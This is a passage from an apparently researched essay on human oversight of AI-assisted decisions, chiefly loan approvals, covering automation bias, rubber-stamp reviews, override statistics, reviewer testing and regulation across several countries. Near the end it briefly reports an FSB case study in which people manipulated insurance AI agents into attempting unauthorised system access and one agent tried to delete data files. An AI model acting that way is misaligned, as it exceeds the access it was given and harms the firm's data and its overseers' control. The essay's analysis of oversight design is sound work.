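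Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to check the AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find polyps in the bowel. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction (795 examinations) to 22.4% in the three months after (648 examinations).

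This was an observational study, so something else may have caused the fall. The centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the later period, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The result is still worrying for any system that relies on a human as backup. A lending officer who has stopped assessing applications herself may be less able to do so when the model fails.

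### Seconds and clicks

Even a skilled reviewer can notice only so much in a short time. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system had picked out claims for tests or procedures that Cigna would not pay for given the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed off the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 of them took about ten seconds.

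Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures by checking that doctors have submitted the right codes. It said nobody is denied care, because the check happens after treatment, and that doctors can resubmit a claim or appeal. It also said the process is simple sorting technology and does not use AI.

If so, these were not strictly AI-assisted decisions, and a clear mismatch between two codes may not need much medical review. But then the doctor's signature adds very little, and a patient whose claim is denied may still face a bill. We can't tell from the average how long a doctor spent on any particular claim, but it is too short for doctors to have read the patient's records in most of these cases.

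More time would not necessarily solve the problem. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline marks or the system's known weaknesses. They also wanted a clearer idea of their role and what the AI could do.

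The study consisted of design workshops and did not compare error rates, so it cannot show that selective checking catches more mistakes. It does suggest why reviewers with too many cases might stop checking carefully. Selective checking also creates a legal risk, because decisions that nobody reviews may no longer count as human decisions under data protection law.

A tool's design can make it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. The Home Office tool Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases recommends which immigration cases officials should act on and how, according to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained. The group and *The Guardian*'s 2024 report said that officials had to give a written explanation for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The Home Office described the tool as a rules-based workflow system and said that a caseworker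 reviewed every recommendation on its individual merits.

It is sensible to ask officials for their reasons when they reject a recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend giving users a way to justify overrides, since some of the professionals in their experiment overrode the fair AI to favour applicants they already preferred. But if only rejections need a reason, an official with a long queue can save several minutes by agreeing, and a manager who later sees few rejections may conclude that the recommendations are excellent. The Home Office could remove most of this incentive by asking for a short reason either way, or by asking officials to explain a random sample of acceptances.

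### What a 2% override rate means

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a widely repeated finding that radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of more than 32,000 scans, and were right nearly nine times in ten when they disagreed with it. The article presents this as evidence of the value of human judgement.

The figure comes from a study of Aidoc's software for detecting pulmonary embolism at a large New York hospital network. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports that Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, a radiologist at Northwell's medical school, presented the study at a conference in 2024. The researchers compared the software's results with radiologists' reports on 32,501 scans. According to Respiratory Therapy, the two agreed on 97.8% of them, which leaves about 715 disagreements. In the published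 version, the software was right in 11.3% of these disagreements, or about 80, compared with 23% in the conference version.

"Overrode" is a misleading word for those disagreements because the radiologists were reading every scan themselves. Many disagreements arose because they found a clot that the software had not flagged, and they found 15% of the confirmed clots without its help. This is hard to see in the 2% figure because most patients in such studies have no clot, and clear scans are easy to agree on. In the large study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, which shows the same imbalance, radiologists disagreed with the software 16% of the time when it reported a clot and 3% of the time when it did not.

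The radiologists in the New York study also knew what the software had found, so some of their agreement may reflect its influence rather than independent judgment. And if a radiologist and the software both missed a clot, a study that looks for errors only among disagreements would count the scan as a success.

Results can be very different when people and software read the same scans separately. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy of a clinically deployed AI algorithm* (2023) tested software on the scans of 3,316 patients after radiologists had reported on them. Of 717 patients with a clot, the radiologists missed 60 and the software missed 23, so the software would have been the more useful check. This study also examined only the scans on which the two disagreed, so it could not count clots that both missed.

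The New York radiologists clearly added something, since they found hundreds of clots that the software had missed. What cannot be inferred is that a 2% override rate is a healthy one. Suppose three lending officers each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong:

| Officer | Recommendations overridden | Errors corrected | Good recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
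| Reads carefully | 20 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Overrides at random | 20 | 1 | 19 | 68 |
| Always agrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The first two officers both override 2% of recommendations, but one removes 20 mistakes and the other adds 18. The officer who always agrees does better than the one who overrides at random. If the system had made only two mistakes in 1,000, a perfect reviewer would have overridden 0.2% of its recommendations. A target for overrides would therefore reward officers even for rejecting good advice.

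### Measuring what the reviewer adds

To tell careful agreement from passive approval, a bank needs to know how often the reviewer is right when the system is wrong. It can find out in several ways.

A bank could test how well its loan officers catch errors in AI advice by adding old applications with known outcomes to their queue and attaching wrong recommendations to them. If an officer catches 30 of 40 planted errors, her detection rate is 75%. The bank should also plant correct recommendations, or an officer could score perfectly by rejecting every recommendation.

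The planted cases have to resemble the mistakes the system makes, and the bank must make sure that none of them can affect a real customer. The bank also needs enough cases to estimate an officer's detection rate well, because an officer who catches eight out of ten might have a true rate anywhere between about 45% and 97%.

Another method is to have the officer read the file and enter a provisional decision before she sees the system's recommendation, then let her change her mind. Suppose that in 40 cases her first answer was right and the system's was wrong. If she switched to the system's answer in 30 of them, the advice misled her in three-quarters of those cases. The same record shows how often she corrected her own mistakes after seeing good advice, and how often she kept her wrong answer despite it.

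This takes longer, so a bank might do it for one application in 20. A random sample would also keep officers in practice at assessing files themselves, which may slow the loss of skill.

Both methods require the bank to know which answer was right, so it must audit outcomes. A hospital can check scans against later diagnoses. A bank has a harder task, because it sees whether borrowers repay but not whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its records won't show which refusals were mistakes. It could approve a small random sample of applicants whom it would narrowly have refused, and see how many repay. If that is too risky, a panel that has seen neither the score nor the original decision could reassess some refusals.

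An audit of outcomes should compare the officers' final decisions, as well as the scores, between groups of applicants. The Joint Research Centre used this comparison to find discrimination that no single participant's choices would have revealed. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. For example, an officer might learn that she approves self-employed applicants less often than her colleagues do at the same score, with no fewer defaults, and would then know specifically what to correct.

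## What regulators require of AI-assisted decisions

Banks that plant errors to test their reviewers mostly do so by choice. The controls that regulators require or recommend begin before any officer sees a score and continue after the applicant receives her letter. These controls come from several countries and sectors, and only some would bind the British bank in the loan example. Canada's rules, for instance, apply to federal departments, but they define more precisely than most when a human must decide.

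### Before the first application

Someone has to work out what could go wrong before the system goes live. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a binding policy but not a statute, requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before putting a system into production. They must publish the results and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

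Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes cases where an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by describing its system as decision support, as a company may be tempted to do under data protection law.

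The assessment is a scored questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it covers effects on ecosystems and on people's rights, health and economic interests, as well as how long a decision lasts and whether it can be reversed. The score puts the project at one of four levels, which determine the safeguards the department must adopt.

| Impact level | Likely effects of the decision | Who may make it |
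|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system alone |
| 2 | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system alone |
| 3 | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | A human must make the final decision |
| 4 | Very high and irreversible | A human must make the final decision |

Refusing a personal loan might well be rated level 2, since the applicant can try another lender or apply again. If so, a Canadian department that made such loans could let software refuse applications, as long as it met the other requirements and no other law prevented it.

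Suppose a project scores 58% of the maximum for risk, which puts it at level 3, where a human must make the final decision. If it also earns at least 80% of the marks available for safeguards, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score and the project drops to level 2, where that is no longer required. This is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the department answers the questionnaire about its own project and has a reason to answer generously.

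Outside reviewers are one check on that. The Government of Canada (2025) requires peer review for projects at levels 2 to 4, with at least one expert at levels 2 and 3. Its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows departments to choose academics, civil society researchers, officials from other public bodies or outside vendors. Publishing the assessment is another check, but it only helps if someone reads it and objects.

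US federal agencies work under a narrower definition. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services such as credit. Agencies had a year to meet minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use and an impact assessment, or stop using them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. If an official treats a score as a minor consideration, the system may fall outside the memorandum but would still fall within Canada's directive.

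The British bank must already, by law, assess high-risk processing of personal data before it begins. An EU bank will also have to comply with Article 27 of the AI Act, which requires lenders to assess a credit-scoring system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The lender must identify who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system, and what the lender will do if harm occurs.

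Specialists normally validate the model as a separate job, testing it on the bank's own past applicants. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published draft practices for financial firms in June 2026 and a final version in October. In the draft, the FSB recommends that, where possible, firms set pass marks before they see the results, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough.

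Testing is useful only if it can lead a firm to reject a model. The draft describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the existing non-AI model. The new model did not consistently perform better, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use, so the bank postponed it and kept the old one. The FSB also thinks that credit decisions may need more explainable models than fraud detection does. If a firm cannot make up for a model's opacity with other controls, it should consider a simpler model, even one that performs worse.

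A model that passes these tests has passed them for one purpose, which the head of retail lending should write down. A score built for small personal loans may be badly wrong about mortgages, and someone will eventually want to use it for them. The AI Act requires deployers to follow the supplier's instructions for use. Under the Act, a company that uses a system for a high-risk purpose its supplier did not intend can also take on the supplier's legal duties. A bank could do this without expecting to if its officers paste bank statements into a general-purpose chatbot and ask whether to lend.

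Supplier checks are the last step before launch, and the purchasing and risk teams usually share them. The FSB's draft recommends asking whether the supplier designed the system so that the bank's staff can oversee it, and how much human oversight the supplier provides when it releases a new version. The second question matters because an update can immediately make all the bank's testing out of date. A contract that requires notice of updates and time to test them would partly protect the bank.

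### While the officer decides

The AI Act splits responsibility for the officer's review between the supplier and the bank. As Bauer summarises it, Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority.

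These duties are law but do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Neither article sets a minimum time for each case, so a well-trained officer with full authority could still have too many files to read. She might also have a reason not to look closely, for example if her bank pays her by the number of files she closes. The FSB's draft says a reviewer needs an incentive to intervene as well as the ability and authority, and suggests performance measures that reward good oversight.

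Bauer doubts that regulators can verify whether a reviewer is able to catch errors. They can see that the bank appointed and trained her, but these are poor proxies for how she performs. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians used AI to look for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI's help.

According to Bauer, the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk make clear that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of that class if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn its output.

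American health insurers face stricter rules about who decides. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the government's health cover for older and disabled people. Federal regulations require a physician or another suitable health professional with expertise in the relevant field to review a case before such a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary. The agency that runs Medicare has said plans may use algorithms to assist, but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances.

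California law has gone further since January 2025. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. An AI tool may not, though it may approve care by itself. Allowing this makes sense in health insurance, where a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money but a mistaken refusal can deprive a patient of treatment. It would suit lending less well, because a mistaken approval can also harm the borrower.

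Requiring a qualified person does not guarantee that the person reads anything, since the people who signed off Cigna's refusals in batches were doctors. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, addresses this more directly by requiring an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. To comply, an insurer would have to give its medical director enough time for each review, and an insurer that did not would leave evidence in its logs.

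### After the letter goes out

The applicant can question the software's role only if she knows it had one. Canada's directive requires departments to give notice before the decision. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems for credit scoring, recruitment and similar uses will have to tell people when the system makes or assists a decision about them. The FSB's June draft of voluntary practices is less strict. It says that appropriate transparency does not always mean disclosing the use of AI, but may include telling customers when AI could materially influence a decision about them.

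From 10 December 2026, Australia will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use in decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. They must also describe the kinds of decision involved. The duty covers programs that make a decision and programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to one, so a bank cannot leave out a scoring model just because an officer makes the final decision.

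But this duty only requires the bank to publish a policy, not to write to the applicant. She would have to find the policy, which would state that the bank uses software to assess loans but include nothing about her own. Journalists, researchers and the regulator may find it more useful than she does.

Article 86 of the AI Act suits the applicant's problem better. She can ask for an explanation if a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so she has this right even if an officer read her file carefully. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

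The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but it postponed the part of the Act that defines which systems are high-risk. Article 86 depends on that definition, so an applicant probably cannot rely on the article before December 2027.

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used AI. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, and the lender cannot just say that she failed to achieve a qualifying score. A lender that cannot find out why its model gave her a low score therefore has a legal problem, even if the model is accurate. The weakness of this requirement is that software can generate plausible reasons after the decision. If the officer refused the loan because the score was low, and a program then chose "insufficient income" from a list, the applicant may spend months trying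 to fix the wrong problem.

An explanation is of limited use unless someone can change the result. The US memorandum directs agencies to give people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The FSB's draft treats appeals as a form of human oversight, and gives the example of a customer who suspects bias and contests an AI-enabled loan refusal. A second reviewer who sees only the same score and the first officer's conclusion is likely to repeat any mistake. She needs the original documents and anything new the applicant has sent.

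All of this depends on records. Article 26 will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, and banks must keep them with the other records that financial law requires. Six months alone would be too short, because a UK customer can generally take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service up to six years after the event, when logs kept for only six months would be gone. The problem is worse for Canadian visa applicants because the immigration department deletes some of its processing material every day.

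Monitoring is meant to catch problems that individual complaints miss. The FSB's draft recommends that people other than a system's designers monitor it. They should also look for reviewers who approve everything and reviewers who override the system so often that something must be wrong with it. An override log can be misleading, as the three lending officers in the earlier comparison showed, so it is better used to choose files to examine than to measure performance.

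### The case against checking outputs one at a time

Officials from the Bank of England and the FSB, discussing generative AI, prioritized overall accountability over having a human in the loop. According to Alexander, they want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before using the technology.

Officers who review applications individually can miss a rise in the rate at which the system recommends refusal. Suppose the bank has 40 lending officers, each of whom sees five self-employed applicants a week, and the system normally recommends refusing 20% of them. The supplier then releases an update that raises the rate to 35%. Each officer now sees one or two such recommendations a week instead of one. She has no reason to notice the change, and every refusal may look defensible. Across the bank, recommended refusals have risen from 40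 a week to 70, which anyone who looked at the total would see.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a way to organise the work so that someone does look. They separate at least three layers of oversight:

- **Real-time oversight** corrects or stops single outputs before they do harm. In their example, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-written report on a patient.
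- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns over many cases and changes the system, the task or the organisation. A designer might notice that a model has drifted and retrain it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to insist on retraining.

At the bank, the lending officer would work in the first layer, the model team in the second and the compliance department in the third. The head of retail lending would have to make sure that the three groups talk to each other. If an officer notices that the system misreads payslips from one employer but has nobody to tell, she can correct her own files, but her colleagues will keep refusing applicants because of the same error. Gaube and colleagues propose the framework but have not tested whether organisations that adopt it make fewer errors.

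The FSB's final practices take the same broad view. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists twelve, of which human oversight is one. Four concern the whole organisation: strategic direction, accountability, risk management and the ability to adapt. The other eight cover the life of a system: risk assessment, choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and suppliers. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a July presentation, describes the practices as a reference mainly for boards and senior managers. They are voluntary, but a supervisor could still ask a bank why it had ignored them.

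Yet the FSB, if anything, put more weight on human approval between June and October. The final version calls for more intensive human oversight of AI agents in higher-risk uses, and for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". One of its case studies helps explain the caution. During tests at a large life insurer, people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

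I don't think the two positions conflict. People soon stop reading if they approve everything, but they can give each action some thought if they approve only the few riskiest. Somebody responsible for the whole process has to decide which actions those are.

Shankar S, in *Response to Consultation*, objected that in several of the draft's examples the system itself triggers human review, such as when its confidence in an answer is low. This safeguard fails when the system is confident but wrong. He proposed that firms check whether the trigger, the information the overseer sees and the means of stopping the system are each independent of the system. He is a consultant who promotes his own governance standard, but his point is good and easy to apply. A rule that a lending agent must request approval whenever it is unsure relies on the agent's own estimate of its confidence. The bank could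 instead have its payment software block any loan above £10,000 until an officer releases it, regardless of the agent's confidence.

Shankar S made another criticism that applies to process-level control in general. A bank can adopt all twelve practices on paper and still be unable to show that any of them worked when it refused a particular applicant. Good average results do not help her if she is among the 2% of applicants the process wrongly refuses, because she needs somebody to look at her case. Laws that require a person to consider each decision, such as Arizona's, apply however well the insurer runs the rest of the process. So a bank needs both controls over the process and a record of the individual decision.

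### A decision file for the loan

The officer should write her part of that record as she works. If she writes it a month later in response to a complaint, she may give reasons she did not have at the time. A language model that drafts it for her could do the same within seconds. The bank's software can fill in the score, the model version and when she opened each document.

Suppose the applicant became self-employed last year and wants to borrow £10,000. Her file might look like this. The last column separates legal duties from guidance and gives the UK position unless it names another place.

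| Entry | What the file records | Law or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What the system advised | Refusal, with a 14% estimated chance of default against the bank's limit of 12%. Short self-employment counted most. Model version and date. | Guidance. EU law will require banks to keep the system's logs from December 2027. |
| What the officer checked | Six months of bank statements, the latest tax return and the applicant's letter about her business, all opened before the score. | Law: FCA rules require a reasonable assessment of whether she can afford the loan. Draft guidance: the ICO expects a record of what the reviewer did. |
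| Why she agreed | She gave the short self-employment little weight, because the model underrates such applicants. But after rent, bills and existing debts the applicant has about £390 a month left, and the repayment would be £365. | Guidance. US law entitles applicants to specific reasons, and Article 86 will let people in the EU ask for the main elements of a decision. |
| What the bank told the applicant | The reason for refusal, the part the software played, the credit reference agency the bank used, and how to complain. | Law: the bank must name the agency if its information led to the refusal. Guidance: mentioning the software, unless the decision counts as automated. |
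| Who can reopen the case | A senior underwriter who did not handle the application and has power to approve it. After that, the Financial Ombudsman Service. | Law: a complaints procedure and access to the ombudsman. Guidance: a fresh review by an underwriter, which becomes a legal right if the decision counts as automated. |

The file shows that the officer agreed with the system but for a different reason. If the applicant comes back with a signed contract worth another £400 a month, the underwriter can see that it answers the officer's objection, even if the score has not changed.

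## Whether AI assistance should raise the standard

The decision file for the refused loan has entries that a purely human refusal would not need, such as the model's version and the officer's reasons for accepting the model's output. These entries seem to set a higher standard, but people often mean different things by "a higher standard".

### Three meanings of a higher standard

Raising the standard could mean that the bank must get better results. If officers working alone decided 8% of applications wrongly, the bank would have to bring the error rate below 8% once it bought the software. It could also mean that the bank needs more controls to get the same results as before, such as testing the model and checking it again after each update. Or it could mean that the bank must produce more evidence, so that an outsider can see how it chose the model and how its officers used it.

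A bank can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. For example, it could test its model thoroughly but not record the tests, or fully document a model that performs worse than its staff did.

Regulators mostly ask for more controls and more proof. The FSB's June draft favours "technology-neutral" approaches to AI risk, but also suggests that firms strengthen their risk frameworks, or write new ones, where existing ones do not address opaque reasoning, autonomy or poor human oversight. *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), UK government guidance for teams that design, buy or run AI products, puts more weight on proof. It says that a key part of responsible use is understanding the risks and being able to justify how the team handles them.

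Academic critics make similar demands. Green, who found that policies rely too heavily on human oversight, would require public bodies to justify an algorithm's use and produce evidence that the planned oversight works before adopting the algorithm. Gillis proposes an extra control, with regulators requiring tests of the whole decision-making system, including the officers.

Regulators less often demand better results. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes close, because its safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver meets. But the Act covers vehicles that drive themselves, and UK lending rules set no comparable target for a bank whose officers consult a score.

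### Singapore's principle

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, stated the equal standard early, in the principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) that it released on 12 November 2018. Under one principle, firms must hold decisions driven by AI and data analytics to "at least the same ethical standards as human-driven decisions", as reprinted in FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*. Cleary Gottlieb's *Meet FEAT* (2018) reports that the principles were believed to be the first guidelines on these technologies from any central bank or financial regulator.

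The words "at least" set a minimum. A bank cannot excuse an unfair refusal by saying that software suggested it, but it does not have to be fairer than before. The same principles also require work that a purely human decision would not. Someone with suitable authority inside the firm must approve the use of AI, and the firm must regularly review its models and data for accuracy and unintended bias.

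Since then, MAS has added controls without setting a higher ethical standard. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on managing AI risk, which Stephenson Harwood's *Understanding the MAS Consultation Paper on AI risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2025) describes as building on FEAT with "more rigorous" expectations. In March 2026 it published a toolkit and a handbook, which a consortium of financial firms and other industry partners helped write (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026)).

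MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations as clear accountability, management of AI risks from design to retirement, control of risks from other companies' AI, and effort in proportion to risk. These do not include an accuracy target. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) adds that firms are accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, whoever built it.

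Firms have until October 2027 before the expectations on oversight and risk management take effect, and another year before those on controls over the life of a system do, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The guidelines already cover AI agents, but Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS will ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful.

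### The argument in steps

The case for more controls and more proof goes like this:

1. Whoever makes a decision must be able to justify it.
2. AI assistance adds things to justify: the choice of tool, the data behind it, and how far the person relied on it.
3. A fault in the tool can repeat across many cases.
4. The tool's reasoning may be opaque.
5. The person who reviews its advice may miss many of its mistakes.
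6. Therefore, controls designed for people working alone are no longer enough.

Few people dispute that decision-makers must be able to justify what they do, but how much justification they owe depends on the stakes. A bank that declines a £200 overdraft owes its customer less explanation than a surgeon owes a patient before an operation. The duty to justify therefore supports heavy controls only for high-stakes decisions.

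AI adds things to justify, though more for the bank than for the officer. The bank can justify its choice of model once for all files, so the work per decision falls as the number of files grows. The officer has to justify her own reliance on the model. Software can also make justification easier. Two officers working without it may treat similar applicants differently for reasons neither could state. A conventional scoring model gives identical files the same score, and the bank can rerun last month's applications with one fact changed to see how the results would differ.

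The FSB accepts that firms struggle to explain some conventional models as well as AI models. Human reasoning can also be opaque, since people often misjudge their own motives. But an officer can question a colleague about doubtful advice, while they may have no way to find out how a model produced a score. A bank that cannot explain its model must therefore rely more on testing it.

In experiments, reviewers miss many errors, and the FSB lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight among the misconceptions that weaken it. But this counts against the old arrangements too, because a supervisor who checked junior officers' files before the bank bought any software would also have missed errors.

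Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the old controls depended on something AI has changed. UK financial firms have disputed this. Respondents to the 2022 discussion paper from the Bank of England and the FCA said that existing governance, including the Senior Managers Regime, was sufficient for AI's risks, though they thought the principles for managing models needed strengthening or clarifying in places (Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*). Many respondents would have had to pay for any new controls, and all of them replied before banks began to use AI agents widely.

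Their answer is plausible for a bank that already validates its credit models and tracks results across all its customers. It is much less plausible for a bank that relies mainly on a supervisor reading some of each officer's files, because that control depends on the number of files staying manageable.

### More files and fewer errors per file

Suppose the bank's officers decide 1,000 applications a month without AI and get 8% of them wrong, which is 80 wrong decisions. The bank then buys a system that recommends an outcome for each application, and the monthly volume rises to 5,000. Only 4% of the recommendations are wrong, but that is 200 errors. If the officers catch 30% of them, 140 wrong decisions remain.

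The number of errors left after review is:

N × e × (1 − d)

Here N is the number of files, e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and d is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers detect and correct. For this bank, 5,000 × 0.04 × 0.7 = 140.

| Arrangement | Files | Errors before review | Share caught | Errors left | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 1,000 | 80 | None | 80 | 8% |
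| AI without review | 5,000 | 200 | None | 200 | 4% |
| AI with weak review | 5,000 | 200 | 30% | 140 | 2.8% |
| AI with stronger review | 5,000 | 200 | 60% | 80 | 1.6% |

Each applicant is less likely to receive a wrong decision than before, but the bank makes 75% more wrong decisions in total. To bring the total back to 80, officers would have to catch 60% of the errors instead of 30%. If they kept catching 30%, the supplier would have to reduce the model's error rate from 4% to about 2.3%.

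Review also becomes harder as volume grows. If the bank has 100 hours a month for reading files, each of the original 1,000 files gets six minutes, but each of 5,000 gets only 72 seconds. The officers would have to catch twice as many errors with a fifth of the time per file. Giving every file six minutes again would take 500 hours. The bank cannot treat d as fixed, because it will probably fall as N rises unless the bank adds reviewers or gives them better tools.

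Some firms already face this pressure. The FSB describes a large insurer whose underwriters receive about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment. Preparing one used to take one to three days, but software now drafts it in about 45 seconds for the underwriters to review. At that speed, review time may limit how many assessments the insurer can issue.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* uses the same fivefold growth to show how review can shrink without anyone deciding to weaken it. In its example, an insurer goes from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week without enlarging its review team, so it starts checking only a sample, perhaps 10% and later 5%.

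At the bank, a 10% sample would give officers 12 minutes for each of 500 files. Even if they caught every error in the sample, they would correct only about 20 of the 200 errors. Sampling is therefore a poor way to correct individual applicants' decisions, but it can still reduce later errors. If 15 of those 20 errors involved self-employed people, the bank would know which part of the model to fix, and fixing it would lower e for every later applicant.

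The formula leaves out the errors reviewers add when they overturn correct recommendations. If the officers wrongly rejected 1% of the 4,800 correct ones, they would add 48 errors, raising the total from 140 to 188.

It also cannot show whether a higher total is bad, because that depends on where the extra 4,000 files came from. If these people would otherwise have applied to other banks, where officers working alone would also have got 8% wrong, the fair comparison is between 400 errors in 5,000 decisions without AI and 140 with it, which is a large improvement.

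But the bank might instead use cheap analysis to start, for example, reassessing existing customers every month and cutting some people's credit limits. Errors in those decisions would harm customers the bank would otherwise have left alone. Regulators would miss this harm if they looked only at the error rate, but if they looked only at the total number of errors, they might stop the bank from serving more people more accurately.

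### When the errors are shared

The 140 remaining errors would matter more if they had a common cause. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 applicants recently became self-employed, and a flaw in how the model assesses them causes 120 of the errors. The bank then gets 48% of their applications wrong and only about 0.4% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is still 2.8%, so a manager who saw only that figure would not know that the system was nearly useless for one group.

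Shared errors also make a second opinion less valuable. A creditworthy applicant might apply to three lenders. If officers at each lender work without AI and wrongly refuse 8% of such applicants, independently of one another, the chance that all three refuse her is about 1 in 2,000. The lenders might instead all use the same model, which wrongly recommends refusing 4% of such applicants, with reviewers at each lender independently catching 30% of those mistakes. Each lender would then wrongly refuse fewer applicants, but the chance that all three refuse her would rise to about 1 in 73, roughly 27 times as high.

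The FSB warned about this kind of correlation mainly because firms that use common models might all sell the same assets in a crisis. Responding to the FSB's draft, the research group AI Standards Lab argued that correlated errors are also an epistemic risk (a risk to what people can know), not only a supply-chain one. In the case of the three refusals, for example, another lender might take the earlier ones as confirmation that the applicant is a bad risk, although they all repeat one mistake.

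Acting on a mistake can also make it harder to find. If the bank refuses most self-employed people, its next model will have few examples of them repaying. The FSB notes that biased outcomes can become new data and entrench the bias in later decisions.

Human errors can be shared as well. A badly written lending policy misleads every officer who follows it, and officers who trained together may have the same prejudices. But when the shared errors are in software, the bank can correct them all at once. Persuading 40 officers to stop underrating self-employed people might take months of training, while a single change to the model could reach every file the next day. This helps only if someone looks for patterns across the files.

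### The case for an equal standard

Technology-neutral rules seem to imply that a decision must meet the same standard with or without AI. If an officer may lawfully refuse an applicant after spending six minutes on her file, it is odd to demand more because the officer also had a good forecast of whether she would repay. The usual reply is that the duty stays the same and only the work needed to meet it grows. That is fair only if the extra work achieves something. If a bank must fill in a form for every use of AI, and the forms have no effect on its errors, it faces a heavier burden under a supposedly neutral rule.

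Unaided people also make mistakes, and organisations rarely measure them. Hardoon (2026), in *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, calls this a subtle inconsistency. He is a former chief data officer of MAS, and the article credits him with writing the FEAT principles. In his example, call-centre managers demand full transcripts and an off switch for AI voice agents but check human operators on the same calls by occasional sampling and a supervisor's impression. He would judge people, AI systems and combinations of the two by the same measurable properties.

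Hardoon's article is an opinion piece with no new data on how often unaided people err. He wants organisations to measure people as closely as they now measure software, including by monitoring fatigue in real time, and he accepts that many employees would find this dehumanising. The article does not support lighter governance of AI. For an AI-assisted loan, his approach would mean testing the officer as well as the model, and a bank could do much of that by auditing outcomes, without monitoring officers as they work.

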